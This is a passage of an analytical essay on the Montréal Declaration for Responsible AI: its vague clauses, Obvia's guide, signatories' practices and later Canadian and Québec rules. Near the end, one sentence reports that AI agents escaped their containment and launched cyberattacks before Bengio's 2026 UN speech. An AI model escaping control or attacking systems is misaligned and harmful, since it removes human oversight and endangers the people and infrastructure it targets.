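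The glossary matters because, under clause 9.5, it is unreasonable to blame the people involved when a reliable system, used as intended, causes harm. Read literally, the clause would excuse an agency whose software does slightly better than a coin toss. A sensible reader would take "strict" to mean far more than 51 per cent, but would have to choose the threshold themselves.

Clause 6.1 clearly forbids software that singles out an ethnic group because past investigators did so, but it does not specify how the agency should measure the problem. The agency might compare how often the software flags members of each group, or how often it flags them wrongly, and a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Privacy also brings the principles into conflict, because a fraud check depends on data that some claimants would rather withhold, and clause 3.6 gives them extensive control over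 how that data is collected and used.

The Declaration is also unclear about who checks the software. Clause 5.3 opens the code to "relevant public authorities and stakeholders", but in this example the relevant authority could be another office of the same government. Clause 5.4 requires someone to report errors to the people affected, but no clause gives a claimant a right to appeal or to recover lost payments. This omission is hard to excuse because, according to Gibert's summary of the written submissions, Québec's order of engineers had asked the drafters for quick and transparent handling of complaints from people harmed by an AI system.

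### Interpretation and Obvia's guide

Defenders can reply that nobody should expect principles to contain error rates. Raso herself calls the breadth of the principles unsurprising, since written constitutions and statutes also depend on interpretation. The preamble asks readers to take the social, cultural, political and legal context into account, and an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be unacceptable for prison sentences. Clause 5.2 shows that relying on context can work well. It ties the justification to what people would demand of a human decision-maker, which brings in whatever standard already applies to welfare officials. That standard can rise over time without any change to the text.

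But constitutions have courts to interpret them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI with medicine, whose ethical principles are about as general. Doctors have a shared duty to patients, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI developers lack all of these, so he warns that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political disagreement. The two readings of clause 6.3 in the welfare example are one such disagreement.

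Others have since tried to supply the missing methods. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI lists several tools on its website, including a guide for the health sector. *Action IA* (2024), the record of a one-day event, includes an IVADO talk on how to put the Declaration into practice. The most direct attempt is Obvia's reflection guide, first published in French in 2021. An organisation had commissioned a tool related to the Declaration, so it wanted more than the text itself. The guide has 41 questions for the people who design, run and manage AI systems. They answer on a scale from "A lot" to "No" and then suggest improvements.

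Some of these questions are more practical for the welfare agency than the clauses they are based on. Examples are whether the developers used data representative of society's social and cultural diversity, whether the software can pigeonhole people into profiles or stereotypes, and whether the agency can trace the different parts of the system if a problem or a lawsuit arises. To answer the last question honestly, the agency would have to find out whether it could explain, a year later, why the software had flagged a particular person. Finding this out would help a claimant who wanted to challenge the decision.

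Elsewhere the guide is weaker than the Declaration. It has a question about whether government auditors can understand how the system works, but none about publishing the code to everyone. It also omits the duty to tell people that an AI system made a decision about them. So the tool that was supposed to make the Declaration practical leaves out two of its firmest demands on a public agency. The guide also has no pass mark, so the agency could tick "Very little" for its measures against bias, write down a suggestion and start using the software immediately.

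The guide mostly refers to "clients or users", apart from a question about notifying "affected individuals" of errors and leaks. A welfare agency may well think of claimants as its clients, but for the company that sells the software, the client is the agency and the users are its officials. The company's team could therefore answer the questions about stress, privacy and reputation without considering the claimants.

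## What signatories and governments did afterwards

Nothing happens to a signatory who ignores the Declaration. Raso contrasts this with the codes of engineers and lawyers, which are about as broad as the Declaration, and cites the case of Gilles Doré, a Montréal lawyer who wrote an insulting private letter to a judge. The code of Québec's bar required lawyers to behave with objectivity, moderation and dignity, and the bar had an official who could bring a complaint and a disciplinary council that could hear it. The council reprimanded Doré and suspended him for 21 days, and in 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the reprimand.

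Enforcement also makes broad rules clearer. After the ruling, other lawyers knew more about what dignity forbids than they had learned from the code's wording. Nobody has the job of ruling on the Declaration, so the conflict between the two readings of clause 6.3 could remain unresolved indefinitely.

### Ethics and human rights law

In 2019 Amnesty International made a related objection to the ethics principles that technology companies write for themselves. It accepted that such principles are useful when they set higher standards than existing rights do, but said companies were using them to set lower ones and to avoid accountability. Google, for example, published AI principles in 2018 that included accountability to people. In Amnesty's view, these principles did not stop Dragonfly, the company's project for a censored search engine in China, but protests by employees and human rights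 groups seem to have.

Amnesty preferred the Toronto Declaration, which it launched with the digital-rights group Access Now in May 2018, seven months before the Montréal text was final. More than 30 experts drafted the Toronto Declaration, which applies existing duties under international human rights law to machine learning. Under it, states must protect people from discrimination, companies should identify and reduce risks to human rights, and people who are harmed should have a remedy.

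The Toronto Declaration is non-binding, but it has the advantage of resting on human rights law that exists whether or not anyone signs the declaration. A Canadian who suspects that hiring software rejected her because of her ethnic origin can take the employer to a human rights body, whatever the employer thinks of either declaration. The Montréal Declaration also mentions internationally recognised human rights in its preamble, but its clauses do not specify which right she has or where she can complain.

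Some large technology companies sent people to help draft the Toronto Declaration but then avoided endorsing it. According to Amnesty, company representatives feared it "would be used against them to hold them accountable". Whether companies fear being held to a text is a fair test of its force, and the Montréal Declaration probably does worse on that test because signing it creates no duties.

Amnesty mainly criticized rules that companies had written, and it did not discuss the Montréal Declaration, which a university team wrote. Dilhac told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts, or the laws in place of parliaments.

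### Who signed

Slides from November 2021 by Inven-T, a Université de Montréal group that works on responsible innovation, listed 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations as signatories. By 2026, 306 organisations had signed, according to Montreal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*. So an average of five or six organisations joined each month in the first three years, and about two a month after that.

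The page gives details of 25 signatories. Twelve are private companies, seven are non-profit organisations, three are government bodies and two are professional bodies. The page does not categorise the last, a Montréal teaching hospital. None of the companies is a technology giant, and several make medical products. People usually accuse Big Tech of ethics washing, so these signatories are an odd target for the charge.

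The number of signatories is weak evidence of their conduct, because the list records who once made a gesture of support. It still includes the Munich embassy of Užupis, a district of Vilnius that its artists declared a republic, and Interset, a Canadian security-software firm that the British company Micro Focus bought in 2019.

A few signatories have the powers that Raso finds missing. The Chambre des notaires du Québec can discipline notaries, and the Commission d'accès à l'information enforces Québec's privacy law. Such bodies could turn some of the principles into rules for the people they supervise, although signing does not oblige them to.

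### Bretel's interviews

The most direct evidence about signatories comes from Alexandre Bretel, a French doctoral student in AI ethics who spent the autumn of 2023 at Mila. For his *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), he contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations to study the Declaration's real impact, especially in Québec, and obtained about ten interviews. Dilhac was one of his three supervisors, Université de Montréal helped to fund the work, and the Declaration's team published the report on its website.

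Bretel asked organisations why they had signed, how they put the principle of responsibility into practice, and what they thought of the other principles. The interviewees included investment funds, software companies, artists, human rights institutes and centres that help people in difficulty. Some had signed after reflecting on ethics, others after harassment, plagiarism, identity theft or a bereavement. Many treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics, which helps explain why organisations with little connection to computing had signed it.

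The report summarises eleven answers about responsibility. Some describe arrangements inside the organisation:

- One organisation had an ethicist who supervised a project from design to market. Its engineers regarded responsibility as delegated to that person.
- Another, from the social economy (co-operatives and similar bodies), relied on an elected board and one vote per person, however much capital each had contributed.
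- A third wanted users to see the reasoning of its AI model so that they could draw their own conclusions. It hoped to avoid legal claims but was prepared for them.
- A fourth informed and inspected its own members, which could lead to requests for an investigation into professional misconduct.

Other answers are closer to opinions. One interviewee said that young people should learn responsibility and follow the golden rule. Another said that companies must not let their tools be used to threaten human rights and gave China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an example. A third wanted models that outsiders could audit and data that was not "too" personal.

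Bretel does not link any of these arrangements to the Declaration. A co-operative would have an elected board anyway, and the company with the ethicist may have signed because it already cared about ethics. To find out what signing changed, he would have needed to know what each organisation did beforehand or to compare signatories with similar non-signatories. The interviewees were anonymous, so nobody can check their answers against their products.

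The low response rate makes the findings harder to interpret. Organisations that had done something were probably more willing to talk about it, so the majority that did not reply may well have done less. But people ignore requests from students for many reasons. Under the Georgia Tech researchers' test, even a refusal to answer is not conclusive, and an unanswered email is weaker evidence than a refusal.

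Bretel cautiously concluded that the organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced, and he noticed that many used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics in general. He saw no need to update the Declaration's concepts, even for generative AI, though its recommendations might need changing. His supervisor had launched the Declaration, so the lack of success stories in his report is stronger evidence than praise would have been.

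His advice drew on Hans Jonas, Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt, philosophers who wrote about technology and responsibility. He advised signatories to ask whether a project is compatible with human dignity in the long term and what harm it might do. If they could not limit the risks, he said, they should consider a major change or stop the project. He also wanted a more precise definition of responsibility, and clear ways to hold people to account where several layers of management share it. These steps were again voluntary, and he did not propose that signatories report publicly on what they had done.

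### The industry day of June 2024

Six months later, nearly a hundred people met at Ubisoft's research lab in Montréal to discuss responsible AI in industry. In the IVADO talk recorded in *Action IA*, Antoine Congost, who had worked on putting the Declaration into practice, said that few signatory organisations reported any internal changes. He said the Declaration's practical effect was limited, or at least hard to assess.

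Congost gave several reasons. Companies often thought ethics would make them less competitive, particularly in an industry built on collecting personal data. Some found the principles too theoretical, and incentives such as regulation and certification were still too rare. He asked for more training and practical tools, and for clear rules or certificates that would reward companies for complying. Congost wanted the Declaration to succeed, but his explanation is close to that of its critics.

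He also listed successes. Québec's financial regulator had worked with Algora Lab, a research group to which Dilhac belongs, on recommendations for the use of AI in finance. Mila and Obvia had drawn on the Declaration in their internal charters. Most signatories still considered it relevant, and it helped them attract staff, funding and partners. Congost counted this "reputational lever" as a benefit, but if few organisations changed anything, some were improving their reputations with almost no effort, which is what critics mean by ethics washing. His evidence may overlap with Bretel's, because he recommended Bretel's report and made the same point about the Declaration serving as a general code of ethics.

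Pierrich Plusquellec, a Université de Montréal professor who spoke at the same event, gave a clearer example of influence. He had co-founded EmoScienS, which makes software that reads users' facial expressions while they work or play at a screen. He said that the Declaration's principles had helped his team decide to store no images, to let users control the tool at all times and to show the results only to them. These choices limit what the company can do with sensitive data. But the founders had set out to build a model of ethical AI, and they had help from Obvia's researchers and from Vincent Gautrais, one of the Declaration's drafters. The example suggests that the principles can help a company that already wants to follow them.

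### What the drafters wanted from governments

The drafters did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. At the launch, Bengio wrote in The Conversation that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce algorithmic discrimination, and that medical privacy needed stronger laws. The Declaration's introduction, in the *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), also calls on politicians to set up frameworks quickly and to anticipate serious risks.

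According to Dilhac, 35 policy recommendations accompanied the principles. They covered the governance of algorithms, digital literacy, the inclusion of diverse groups and environmental sustainability.

Dilhac explained to the parliamentary committee how a non-binding text might lead to binding ones. He compared the Montréal Declaration with the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on human beings. The Helsinki text is not law either, but ethics committees and medical journals hold researchers to it, so a doctor who ignores it may be unable to run a study or publish the results. No comparable bodies enforce the Montréal Declaration. Dilhac said his team was working to turn its principles into industrial standards and human rights for the digital age, effectively conceding that the text was not enough on its own.

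### The rules that followed

Since 2018 Canada and Québec have introduced several measures on AI and automated decisions. Only the latest names the Declaration.

| Measure | Date | Who must comply | Names the Declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force April 2019 | Federal departments | No |
| Québec's privacy reform, known as Law 25 | Passed September 2021; rules on automated decisions in force September 2023 | Companies and public bodies in Québec | No |
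| AIDA | Introduced June 2022; died January 2025 | Nobody, as it never became law | No |
| Federal AI strategy | June 2026 | Nobody directly | Yes, as a past achievement |

The federal directive requires departments to assess the impact of an automated system before they use it, tell people about it in advance, explain its decisions and offer a way to challenge them. Raso notes that departments have completed these assessments slowly but steadily. The directive gives people the recourse that the Declaration left out, but only against the federal government. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praises the directive's published criteria and reviewable procedures, and argues that Canada should extend such rules to private companies.

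Québec's reform covers private companies. A company that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated processing must tell them so and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. If they ask, it must also give them the reasons and the "principal factors and parameters" behind the decision. The Commission d'accès à l'information can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

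The reform's wording is very close to clause 5.2 of the Declaration, which asks for the "most important factors and parameters". This is the best textual evidence that the Declaration may have influenced a law, although a 2017 French rule on official algorithms also used the word "parameters". The reform also has the same loophole as clause 5.8. An organisation can avoid the duty by having an official approve each decision.

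Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have imposed duties and fines on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued (its session ended) on 6 January 2025. While it was pending, the government issued a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, so companies were again offered commitments to sign before there was a binding law.

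The Government of Canada's *Stratégie nationale d’intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026), released in June, did not revive the bill. It promises new laws on privacy and online safety, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy AI products. The Declaration team recommended certification in 2018, and it was one of the incentives Congost wanted in 2024, but the strategy credits neither. The Declaration appears in the chapter on international alliances, as proof that Canada has led the world in governing AI, but not in the chapter on protecting the public.

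The strategy oddly presents the Declaration as Canada's achievement, although a university team wrote it and no parliament adopted it. Just Security points out that Canada still has no designated oversight authority for AI in the private sector and relies on companies to comply voluntarily. A government that cites the Declaration as a sign of leadership without closing that gap is using it roughly as critics feared, whatever the team intended.

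### Whether the Declaration delayed the law

The order of events fits two opposite accounts. The Declaration may have helped to prepare binding rules, since the federal directive followed within four months and Québec's reform used similar language. Or it may have helped to make voluntary ethics look sufficient, since Canada still has no general AI law nearly eight years later. One of Bretel's interviewees lent some support to the second account, saying that society was leaving new technologies to ethicists for longer and longer because this was cheaper and more flexible for organisations.

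Each event also has an explanation unrelated to the Declaration. Officials were already drafting the federal directive in 2018, while the workshops were under way. Québec's reform followed the European Union's data-protection law, which had applied since May 2018. Prorogation during a crisis over Trudeau's leadership ended AIDA, and would have done so however many companies had signed the Declaration.

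Comparisons with the United States and the European Union don't show what Canada would have done without the Declaration, because both differ from Canada in too many other ways. The United States had no equivalent of the Montréal process and, according to Just Security, has no comprehensive federal AI law. The European Union published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and still passed a binding AI Act in 2024.

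Raso, citing Roberge and colleagues, reports one direct sign of influence on officials. The office of Québec's chief scientist promoted the Declaration and relied on it. But the chief scientist also heads the Fonds de recherche du Québec, which had supported the project from the start, so this is more an example of a sponsor using work it had supported than evidence of influence on outsiders.

Bengio's later statements count against the idea that he wanted principles instead of law or trusted companies to police themselves. On 23 September 2026, he addressed the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind member states. AI agents had recently escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the leading companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions" and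 were racing to make them more powerful. He urged governments to act on a threat he called unprecedented, a description also reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI’s dangers ‘real and imminent,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells UN* (2026).

The day before, Canada and 19 other countries had called for stronger oversight of AI. They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested that the country was not taking a leading role in those efforts.

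Bengio's speech and the joint statement do not show what effect the Declaration had on Canadian law. Better evidence would be an official's advice that a law could wait because companies had signed, or drafting notes showing that Québec took its wording from clause 5.2. Raso and Martin provide neither.
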